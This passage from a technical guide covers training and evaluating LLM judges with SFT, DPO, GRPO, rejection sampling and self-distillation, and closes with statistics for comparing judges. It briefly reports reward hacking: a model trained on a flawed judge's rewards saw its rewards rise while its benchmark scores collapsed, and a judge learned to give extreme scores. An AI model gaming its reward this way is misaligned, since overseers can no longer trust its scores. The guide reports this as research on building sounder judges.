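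Full fine-tuning updates every weight. With the common Adam optimizer, it takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than one 80 GB GPU holds. With LoRA, each weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where the added matrices B and A share a small inner dimension r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. De Oliveira and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32, and ran SFT on a single A100 GPU.

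None of these teams compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same preference data. LoRA is the safer first choice because it costs less and because full fine-tuning without hyperparameter tuning can lower a model's accuracy, as it did with Mistral-Small-24B.

Training saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the developer keeps the one that does best on a set of *validation* pairs, which must be separate from both the training rows and the held-out set. For the other models in their paper, Zhang and Ranganath checked every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. That works for verdict-only targets, where the loss measures the verdict. With rationales, the loss mostly measures wording, so the developer should have each checkpoint write its judgments and compare the checkpoints' accuracy on the validation pairs in both orders.

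Duplicate rows in public datasets can compromise this step. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, removed ties and multilingual pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and found that about 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates. After removing these, they found that about 918 of 1,553 validation rows still had an identical copy in the training set.

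### What correct examples leave out

In SFT, the model trains only on correct judgments, so nothing in the training data marks a judgment as wrong for a given pair. Ye and colleagues explain this weakness with the sentence "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped. Each is correct for some pairs, and they share nearly every word. A model can lower its loss on both by learning the shared wording, without learning to tell which answer has the errors.

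This is mainly a problem with rationales. In a verdict-only row, raising the probability of "A" lowers that of "B", so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to write.

### DPO on a correct and an incorrect judgment

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train language models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. There, the two texts in a pair are answers to a user. When the model in training is a judge, they are two judgments of the same pair of answers, a correct one j⁺ and an incorrect one j⁻. The loss is

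−log σ(β[log(π(j⁺ | x) / π₀(j⁺ | x)) − log(π(j⁻ | x) / π₀(j⁻ | x))])

where π is the judge in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, σ is again the logistic function, and β sets how strongly a given change counts.

At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the correct judgment by 2 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 8, the bracket becomes 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31. Any words the two judgments share before they first differ cancel out, so the loss depends only on the text from that point on.

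The loss depends only on the gap, so it also falls to 0.31 if the correct judgment loses 5 and the incorrect one loses 15, even though the judge has become less likely to write the correct judgment. Developers therefore usually add an SFT term for j⁺. Its weight ranges from one millionth in Con-J to 0.2 in RISE-Judge and 1 in Think-J. When Huang and colleagues removed the term, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.2% to 81.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 83.3% to 82.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

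For each pair of answers, the developer has to generate one judgment that matches the label and one that doesn't. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgments from the untrained model and sorted them accordingly. When all eight verdicts were the same, they gave the model a hint about which answer was better, once true and once false, and had it write a judgment to fit. Without these hints, the accuracy of their judge, Con-J, dropped from 72.4% to 61.3% on text creation and from 85.0% to 77.4% on maths.

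Huang and colleagues trained a second model to write a rationale for any given verdict. This model supplied the incorrect judgment when the judge got a pair right, and the correct judgment when the judge got it wrong.

*FairJudge* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which a stronger teacher model writes the preferred judgment and the current judge writes the rejected one. Because the two judgments differ in authorship as well as quality, the judge may learn to sound like the teacher, much as a judge trained on carelessly built seed pairs learns to recognise which model wrote an answer. Taking both judgments from one model avoids this.

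### Reinforcement learning from the verdict

DPO usually works from a fixed file of judgments. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes new ones throughout training, and the label serves only to score them. Most recent judges use GRPO or a close variant:

1. As in Tan and colleagues' run, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair (eight in Think-J) and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. Huang and colleagues also subtract 0.5 for a badly formatted reply.
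2. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgment's *advantage*.
3. An update raises the probability of every token in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A cap limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the judge close to its starting point.

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

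This reward doesn't measure the quality of the rationale. Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a poor argument that happened to end in the right letter. DPO has a related problem when judgments are sorted only by whether their verdicts match the label. In one example from Ye and colleagues, two answers calculate how many metres of line soldiers must build per day, and the first contains a subtraction error. Con-J correctly chose the second answer, but its rationale called the first one accurate.

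Small details of the reward have large effects. When Huang and colleagues dropped the formatting penalty, their 32-billion-parameter judge fell from 90.5% to 79.4% on RewardBench. When they based the judge's reward on the gap between its scores for the two answers, it learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100.

Generating these judgments takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues used sixteen GPUs for GRPO. De Oliveira and colleagues used eight H100s, compared with one A100 for SFT.

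### Comparing the objectives

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the same two models on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human preferences, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| SFT, verdict only | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| SFT, rationale and verdict | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 83.2% | 83.3% |
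| GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

For Llama, the objective made a big difference. SFT with rationales used the same correct judgments as DPO, so DPO's 8.4-point lead comes largely from also training on incorrect ones. DPO and GRPO did have an advantage, since both started from a model already fine-tuned on 707 carefully chosen examples with explanations by DeepSeek-R1, while the SFT runs mixed those examples in with the rest. Without that initial fine-tuning, DPO still reached 79.1% and GRPO 80.8%.

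For Qwen, verdict-only SFT did as well as DPO and came within 2 points of GRPO. The same method on the same data lowered Llama's score from 68.8% to 54.6%, and its score on safety pairs was 41.5%. A drop that steep may be due to a failed run rather than the method, because verdict-only SFT on a different dataset, HH-RLHF, raised Llama to 72.2%.

In the paper's results, Qwen's scores for SFT with rationales match its scores for PPO, another reinforcement learning method, in every category. Llama's GRPO scores also match its scores for a third method, Reinforce++, in every category. At least one set of scores in each pair is probably a copying error, so some of the figures above are uncertain. The HH-RLHF runs still support the same ranking: SFT with rationales reached 72.2% for Llama and 79.7% for Qwen, while the better of DPO and GRPO reached 81.1% and 82.0%.

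Con-J shows an even larger gap between SFT and DPO. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three in-house datasets of 50,000 to 120,000 human preferences each.

| Training | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on its own correct judgments | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| DPO on correct and incorrect judgments | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Scalar reward model, one answer at a time | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

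SFT barely helped here because the model was imitating text it could already write. The scalar reward model in the last row also uses ordinary supervised training, but it learns directly from the labels, and it came within 3 points of DPO on text creation and within 1 point on the other two. Supervised learning could therefore extract most of the useful information in the labels, but not by imitating rationales.

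The RISE-Judge results don't quite isolate the effect of each training stage. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87.0% without further training and 91.8% after DPO. The base version of the model, which has no instruction training, scored 87.7% after SFT and 92.7% after SFT followed by DPO. Yu and colleagues don't report the base model's score before SFT, so the 0.7-point difference between 87.0% and 87.7% doesn't measure what SFT added. The DPO stage also used the harder questions, those on which GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent, so some of its 5-point gain over SFT alone may come from the questions rather than the objective.

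Wang and colleagues likewise report that SFR-Judge performed worse when trained with SFT alone than with DPO plus an SFT term. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench after training on 680,000 pairs of outputs. RISE-Judge got the same score with 40,000 examples and less than half the parameters, which suggests that choosing difficult examples can make up for a much smaller training set.

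### Four regimes on biomedical pairs

The comparisons so far don't show whether reinforcement learning can replace SFT or should follow it. De Oliveira and colleagues tested both options on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built pairs from five biomedical benchmarks by altering correct answers, for example by changing a number in a clinical formula. For SFT, the judge learned to imitate about 48,000 judgments by Claude Opus 4.6 that agreed with the known labels. For reinforcement learning, it trained on about 27,000 pairs with GRPO. They tested each version on roughly 3,000 other pairs and took the majority of three sampled verdicts.

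| Task | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of clinical trials | 84% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| Clinical calculations | 65% | 71% | 57% | 75% |
| Exam-style questions, three sets | 76% | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| Average of all five benchmarks | 75% | 79% | 69% | 81% |

The best version gained six points, four of them from SFT alone. Adding GRPO raised scores on extraction and calculation, where answers can be partly right, but lowered them slightly on the exam questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both averaged 89% without any training for the task.

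GRPO without SFT made the judge worse than no training. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the model first needs some grounding in the domain. Tan and colleagues got good results applying GRPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B, so that conclusion may hold for this setup but isn't a general rule. The biomedical run made a single pass with five judgments per pair, so it may just have been a poor run. SFT also had an advantage unrelated to the objective, because its targets included reasoning from a much stronger model.

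### Training on the raters' reasons

A reward based on the verdict doesn't use the written reasons that come with some labels, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference. Hong and colleagues use these reasons through *self-distillation*, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives the ordinary judge prompt and writes a judgment. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, also receives the rater's one- or two-sentence reason. At each position in the student's text, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. After training, the judge receives only the ordinary prompt, without a reason.

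This gives the judge a training signal at every token, including those where it picks its criteria. In a sample of 102 judgments, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

Hong and colleagues found that leaving out some positions worked better. At some positions, the reason puts much more of the teacher's probability on one word, such as "Correctness", while at others it spreads the probability over several suitable criteria. They suspect that training on positions of the first kind teaches the student to memorise wording, so their masked version skips the 70% of positions where the reason concentrates the teacher's probability most.

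| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with | Chat | Factuality | Maths (RewardBench 2) | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from verdicts | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Self-distillation | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Self-distillation, masked | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

The benchmarks are RM-Bench, which supplies the chat column, and RewardBench 2. All three judges trained on the same pairs. Written reasons helped where the judge has to decide what matters, while the verdict reward did better on this set of maths problems, where the criterion is obvious. The masked version's lead on the average is less secure, because masking 30% or 50% of positions gained only about half a point over no masking, and Hong and colleagues report those trials on the same two benchmarks. They don't compare self-distillation with SFT on the raters' reasons, which would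 be much simpler to run.

A developer who is already paying for labels should also ask raters for a one-sentence explanation, since this adds little to the cost and keeps this option open.

### When SFT alone is enough

For a small judge of style or helpfulness that returns only a letter, SFT is the right first run and may well be the only one needed. The verdict-only loss already contrasts the two choices. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points from it, and GRPO added less than 2 more. Llama-3-8B collapsed on the same data, which is a reason to compare every trained judge with the untrained model before using it.

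SFT can also be enough for a judge that writes rationales if the training rationales come from a clearly stronger model, as in the biomedical study. It is weakest when the judge is trained for only one round on its own correct judgments, though rejection sampling can be repeated with the improved judge.

If a rationale-writing judge still falls short after SFT, the developer can sample eight judgments for each of a few hundred validation pairs. Where some verdicts are right and others wrong, DPO has both a correct and an incorrect judgment to use, and it takes less compute to try than GRPO. Where all eight are wrong, GRPO gets no signal, and DPO needs hints or a teacher to obtain a correct judgment. If most errors are of this second kind, a stronger base model is likely to help more than a different objective.

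## Training on the judge's own correct verdicts, in repeated rounds

Rationales from raters or a teacher model cost money, but the judge can write its own. In *rejection sampling*, the developer draws several judgments from a model, keeps one whose verdict matches the label, and fine-tunes on it. One round of this barely improved Con-J. Some projects have gotten better results by using the improved judge to write the training data for the next round.

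### The loop

1. For each pair, the current judge writes several judgments, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A script discards the judgments whose verdict contradicts the label and picks one of the rest at random. If none are left, it drops the pair for this round.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the chosen judgments, using ordinary SFT.
4. The new judge takes over at step 1.

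A better judge decides more pairs correctly, so the training set tends to grow and include harder cases. Each round reuses the same pairs, so the developer restarts from the original model every time. With two passes per round, a judge that kept its weights would have trained on those pairs ten times after five rounds.

The labels must come from a source other than the judge. If the judge's own verdicts served as labels, the loop would train it to repeat its existing biases with more confidence.

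### Self-Taught Evaluators

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, ran this loop on Llama-3-70B-Instruct without human preference labels. They took 20,582 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that the open model Mixtral had classed as reasoning. Mixtral answered each request, then wrote a related request with a different meaning and a good answer to it. That second answer serves as the worse answer to the original request because it addresses a different question.

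The judge wrote 15 judgments per pair, or about 309,000 per round. After filtering, Wang and colleagues kept equal numbers of "A" and "B" verdicts.

| Round | RewardBench | MT-Bench, agreement with people | HelpSteer2, average accuracy | HelpSteer2, position-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.4% | 77.8% | 65.5% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 78.7% | 69.5% | 58.8% |
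| 3 | 87.5% | 78.9% | 70.8% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.0% | 60.6% |

On RewardBench, 8.5 of the 12.9 points came in the first round, which wasn't really self-training because Mixtral wrote the judgments. Llama took over in the second round. When Llama judged the same kind of pairs itself in round one, the score rose only about half as much, to 80.0%.

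The gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning, even though every training request came from the reasoning category. Most of the hard chat pairs come from LLMBar, some of whose pairs were built with the same altered-instruction method as the training pairs. The hard chat pairs account for about half of the overall gain, so RewardBench probably overstates how much the judge improved.

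Agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed, though it could not have risen much because the human experts disagreed among themselves. HelpSteer2, a set of answers graded by people, better measures the loop's effect on judging ordinary preferences. Position-consistent accuracy on it rose by about 4 points.

Balancing the verdicts didn't remove position bias. On RewardBench, the fifth-round judge was right 85.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 91.1% when it came second. Wang and colleagues had trained on each pair in only one order, chosen at random, whereas swap augmentation would have included both orders.

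### How much the pairs matter

Asking the model for a bad answer worked less well than altering the instruction. After one round, the judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench with the first method and 83.8% with the second. Park and colleagues had the same problem with OffsetBias.

Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on the human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 annotations. The judge trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on synthetic data after one round (85.6% to 83.9%), but slightly lower after four (87.0% to 87.7%). After four rounds, it was still better on reasoning (85.1% to 82.2%) but worse on the hard chat pairs (77.2% to 80.3%), where the synthetic data resembles the test. This is weak evidence for replacing human labels with synthetic ones, but it does show that a developer with no labels can get close to the accuracy of training on human labels.

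Combining the two sources helped very little. The mixtures scored between 83.3% and 85.8% after one round, while HelpSteer2 alone scored 85.6%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on HelpSteer2 as a scalar reward model, which writes no rationales, reached 88.8%, slightly more than the fifth-round judge.

### What a correct verdict lets through

The filter checks only the final letter. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so its chance of at least one correct verdict in N tries is

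1 − (1/2)^N

For 15 tries, this is 99.997%, so if a judge guessed on all 20,582 pairs, the filter would drop fewer than one on average.

Drawing more samples makes this worse. Suppose a judge always gets 50 of 100 pairs right because it sees the real difference between the answers, and guesses on the other 50.

| Filter | Pairs kept, on average | Share of kept pairs that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
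| One judgment, correct | 75 | 33% |
| At least one of 4 correct | 97 | 48% |
| At least one of 15 correct | 100 | 50% |
| One judgment in each order, both correct | 63 | 20% |
| All 4 correct | 53 | 6% |

An example with a wrong label passes the filter almost as easily. If the judge picks the answer that is actually better 90% of the time, there is still a 79% chance that at least one of 15 verdicts will match the wrong label. The training set then gains a rationale for preferring the worse answer.

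Stricter filters let through fewer lucky guesses, but they also drop pairs that the judge gets right only sometimes, which may be the most useful for training. A reasonable compromise is to record how many samples were correct for each pair and have someone read a few of the pairs with only one or two correct samples.

An accepted rationale can be weak, as one of Wang and colleagues' own examples shows. The task is to find the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers reach 35% by the same calculation. The judge gives both full marks on four of its five criteria, then prefers the first because it uses the term "percentage difference". Altering the instruction had produced an equally good answer, so there was hardly any difference for the judge to cite.

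Repeated sampling can't catch a bad reason that the judge gives every time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but it does so because of the bullets. It could give the same verdict in both orders and in all 15 samples, and training on the judgment would strengthen its preference for lists.

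Judges often reach correct verdicts through flawed reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' rationales with the reasons that human raters had written for HelpSteer3 pairs. They found flawed rationales behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter trained judge. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare when models solved maths problems, because a maths problem has many possible answers and a model seldom reaches the right one by luck.

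Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are correct can make unsound rationales more common. Lai and colleagues found unsound rationales behind 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict, the model's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the unsound share rose to 46.9%. They didn't test rejection sampling, which also accepts judgments based only on the verdict. Their figures also depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided whether each rationale matched them, so some valid rationales may have been counted as unsound because they gave different reasons.

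The reasons behind a judge's verdicts matter more when the verdicts serve as rewards than when they only rank chatbots. Lai and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards from Qwen3-14B and another with rewards from RRM-32B, a specialised judge. The two judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound rationales. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other model's benchmark scores collapsed even as its rewards rose.

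### Filtering on more than the verdict

The easiest remedy is to keep a training example only if the judge picks the right answer in both answer orders. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, did this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that judges answers about images. At first 19% of the data passed the filter, and by the fourth round 43% did. Average accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges, rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, despite a drop in the third round. On the safety pairs in another benchmark, accuracy stayed near 32% because none of the training pairs were designed to cover safety.

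The rationales also seem to have improved. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later rationale was better in 55% of cases and the earlier one in 10%. But Lin and colleagues still found a judgment that favoured style and missed a transcription error in an answer, so filtering for correct verdicts doesn't guarantee sound reasons.

A stronger filter compares each rationale with the reason a rater gave. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what this catches, using two sets of adverts, with a limit of 100 characters, for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the set that the human expert preferred. The expert had listed four points, including that the losing adverts left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. The larger model, o3, found three of them, while o3-mini found none and instead praised the winner's emoji and its heading,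 which promised adverts under 100 characters.

They then trained a judge by reinforcement learning, multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well its reasons matched the raters'. The match with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%, but it had fallen when they rewarded only the verdict. The judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, 7 points above the version trained on verdicts alone. Lai and colleagues used a simpler rule, giving a reward only if both the verdict and the rationale passed. This cut Qwen3-14B's unsound share from 40.0% to 29.2% and raised its accuracy to 76.3%.

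The same check could filter judgments in rejection sampling, but it works much better when it can compare them with reasons written by people. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 rationales that they had labelled as right or wrong. GPT-5-mini classified 49.0% of them correctly when it judged them directly, and 85.7% when it compared their main points with those of the human raters. A developer who asked raters for a sentence of explanation can use those explanations in this filter too.

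DPO can also use the discarded judgments by pairing each with a correct one. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes forming pairs instead by having a model rank the judgments or by preferring those that agree with the majority verdict. Majority voting needs no labels, but it can't correct a consistent bias.

### FARE and 2.5 million samples

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen et al., October 2025) applied rejection sampling on a much larger scale, training two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on 2.5 million labelled samples. About a third of these are preference pairs. In the others, the judge grades a single answer, checks whether it is correct, or finds the faulty step in a solution. About 1.4 million samples came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues made the rest by planting errors in correct software commands and grading answers from 12 models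 against known solutions.

With this much data, they could use new samples in every round, 50,000 for the smaller judge and 250,000 for the larger. Because no sample was reused, they continued training from the latest weights each round. The judge wrote four judgments per sample, and they kept one correct judgment if there were any. A judge that guessed at random would produce at least one correct judgment for 94% of samples.

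They also ordered each round from easy to hard, starting with samples where all four judgments were correct. This raised FARE-8B's score on finding faulty steps from 53.4 to 58.0 but made almost no difference on preference pairs. They removed the rationale from 40% of the smaller judge's samples and 60% of the larger one's, so that both also learned to give a verdict without one.

| Judge | Training for judging | JudgeBench, position-consistent | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
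|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| RM-R1-14B | Reinforcement learning | 46.9% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| FARE-8B | Rejection sampling | 55.7% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reinforcement learning | 54.3% | 65.9% | 81.5% |
| J1-70B | Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | None | 59.4% | 71.7% | 89.9% |
| FARE-20B | Rejection sampling | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.5% |

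PPE Correctness contains pairs with checkable answers, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge can ignore style. FARE-20B beats both of the larger judges trained by reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks. But gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from, was already within a point or so of J1-70B on two of them and 7 points ahead on the third. The table is therefore better evidence about the starting models than about the two training methods. The training data differed too, with far fewer pairs for the J1 judges.

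Comparing each FARE judge with its own starting point is more informative. FARE-20B gained 4.9 points on JudgeBench, 2.7 on PPE Correctness and 0.6 on RM-Bench. On the same benchmarks, FARE-8B gained 7.4, 3.3 and 1.1 points over Qwen3-8B-Base, which Xu and colleagues had first fine-tuned on judgments from a larger Qwen model. Gains were larger on less common tasks. FARE-20B's score for finding faulty steps rose from 73.9 to 84.4, and its accuracy at judging whether a model should use a tool rose from 61.3% to 76.7%.

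When the smaller judge gave only a verdict, without a rationale, its average over five pairwise benchmarks rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. Without rationales, FARE-20B's average fell from 72.6% to 72.1%, and its score for finding faulty steps fell by 11 points. A small judge trained this way is worth testing in both modes, because the faster verdict-only mode may also be more accurate.

Xu and colleagues then tested the judges in practical uses, first by having them choose the best of ten answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to each maths problem. Llama's single answers were right 24.7% of the time. FARE-20B's choices were right 50.8% of the time, close to the 53.5% that a perfect judge would reach. When both judges had to explain their choices, FARE-20B scored 49.9% and the untrained gpt-oss-20B only 29.8%, a far larger gap than expected from the benchmarks. FARE-20B also beat the 70-billion-parameter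 SFR-Judge, trained with DPO, by 14 points. This test didn't include the J1 or RM-R1 judges, so it doesn't show how rejection sampling compares with reinforcement learning.

They also used FARE-20B to check answers against references while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 45.2% on six benchmarks, a relative gain of about 14% over one trained with simple text matching. They then gave FARE-20B one more round of rejection sampling on 15,000 pairs of code. Its accuracy at judging software tests rose by 10.5 points, on top of the 11.7 it had already gained over gpt-oss-20B. A developer with a narrow task could start from a judge like this and need far fewer labels.

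### J-Zero and a judge that keeps up

When a judge supplies rewards to a model in training, the model's answers improve and the judge's original training pairs become too easy. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) deals with this by retraining the judge in every round. The system uses no outside questions, answers or labels. A Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver model answers them, and the judge scores the answers.

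The judge trains on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the second, the Challenger splits the task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. Both labels come from how the answers were made, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, so the judge doesn't train on its own verdicts.

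J-Zero's judge is a scalar reward model, so it needs no rejection sampling. Chu and colleagues started with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data.

They checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. Excluding ties, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the first-round labels on Solver–Challenger pairs but only 21.1% on combined answers. The judge trained on equal numbers of both, so only about 55% of its first-round labels were right by this measure. The combined answers became more reliable once the Solver could handle the parts, and Claude later preferred them roughly 70 to 80% of the time. Agreement on Solver–Challenger pairs fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder. Delaying the combined answers until they pass such a check would be an easy improvement to try.

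Despite the poor early labels, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. Nearly all the gain came from pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. Updating the judge also helped the Solver, which finished with an average score of 20.8 on open-ended tasks, compared with 16.4 when the judge was frozen. With the frozen judge, the Solver did about as well for three rounds and then levelled off. A developer can get some of the same benefit without a Challenger by building new pairs from the latest answers of the model being trained.

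## Checking whether the trained judge is good enough

After the last round of training, the developer should score the judge once on the held-out questions. Before doing so, the developer should use the validation pairs to choose between checkpoints, prompts and settings.

The test also needs to compare the judge with its base model before fine-tuning, to measure what training added, and with a strong, well-prompted general model, to determine whether the trained judge is worth using at all.

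### Four checks in order

The first check is whether a script can read the verdicts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checks for missing scores, scores outside the allowed range, duplicated columns and scores that never vary. Scores that never vary are easy to miss because a judge that grades every answer 7 out of 10 still produces valid output.

How unreadable replies are counted can change which model wins a comparison. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 judgments, of which 700 are right, 200 are wrong and 100 are unreadable. Its accuracy is 70% over all replies but 77.8% over the readable ones. Qian and colleagues report only the second kind of figure, which makes models that often break the format look better. Counting unreadable replies as errors makes those models look worse, so it is best to report both figures.

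The second check measures average and position-consistent accuracy for all three models on the same pairs. Each model should get the prompt that suits it. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on legal questions, uses one standard prompt for the general models and each fine-tuned judge's own template. The base model should have the best prompt from the earlier trials. Otherwise, the measured gain from training will include the gain from a better prompt.

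The third check is the judge's score in each category. Here is an invented example with 500 held-out pairs, where a pair counts as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders.

| Category | Pairs | Base model right | Trained judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Everything else | 400 | 295 | 330 |
| All | 500 | 380 (76%) | 400 (80%) |

The trained judge is 4 points better overall but 15 points worse on safety. Mukherjee and Sitaram's full fine-tune had a similar problem. The developer should decide before the test which categories must not get worse, and include enough pairs from each in the test. Checking many categories afterwards raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent categories and a 5% chance in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

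The last check tests the judge on pairs built differently from the training pairs. A random split leaves the same accidental clues in the training and held-out sets, so a judge that relies on those clues will do well on both. If the training pairs contain planted errors, the developer can test on natural answers that people have compared. If the training labels are public votes, pairs with checkable answers make a better test.

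Another option is to edit existing pairs in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) did this with 26 judges of computer code, reordering the answers, renaming variables and adding misleading comments. All 26 gave unstable verdicts. This test needs no new labels because the original ones still apply. Answers from models newer than the training data need a separate test, as Singh and colleagues showed.

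### How much of a score is luck

If a judge has accuracy a on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way with 500 pairs, 7.8 with 100 and 11 with 50, so only large drops in accuracy can be detected in small categories. Judging 500 pairs in both orders doesn't produce 1,000 independent results. Pairs that share a question aren't fully independent either. When pairs do share questions, the developer can estimate the margin by resampling whole questions many times and measuring how much the score varies, a method called the *bootstrap*.

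Two judges tested on the same pairs should be compared with a paired test. In the example, the difference between 76% and 80% may be real even though their separate intervals overlap, because both judges get many of the same easy pairs right, and those pairs don't help show which judge is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs where exactly one judge is right.

| | Trained judge right | Trained judge wrong |
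|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 350 | 30 |
| Base model wrong | 50 | 70 |

If the models were equally good, the 80 disagreements should split about evenly. The test statistic is

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance. In an exact version of the test, which treats the disagreements as coin flips, a split at least this uneven has about a 3% chance of occurring. The estimated gain is 4 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 7.5, so the trained judge is probably better overall, but perhaps only slightly.

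The exact version also works for small categories. Suppose that, on the 100 safety pairs, the base model alone was right on 20 and the trained judge alone on 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. There is therefore stronger evidence for the safety loss than for the overall gain, even though the safety pairs are only a fifth of the data.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

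κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a pairwise test where half the labels are "A", chance agreement is always 50%, so an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6, and kappa adds no information beyond accuracy.

Kappa is more useful with ties or pass-or-fail grades. If people pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. A judge that also passes 90% of answers, but not always the same ones, could have the same 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, with about 541,000 judgments, and found that plain agreement consistently overstated how well judges could tell answers apart.

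### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the judge matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). Its measured accuracy is therefore 82%, and even a perfect judge would score only 90%.

With true accuracy a and label error rate e, the measured accuracy is

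a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Wrong labels also make judges look closer in accuracy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, judges whose true accuracies are 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 8.

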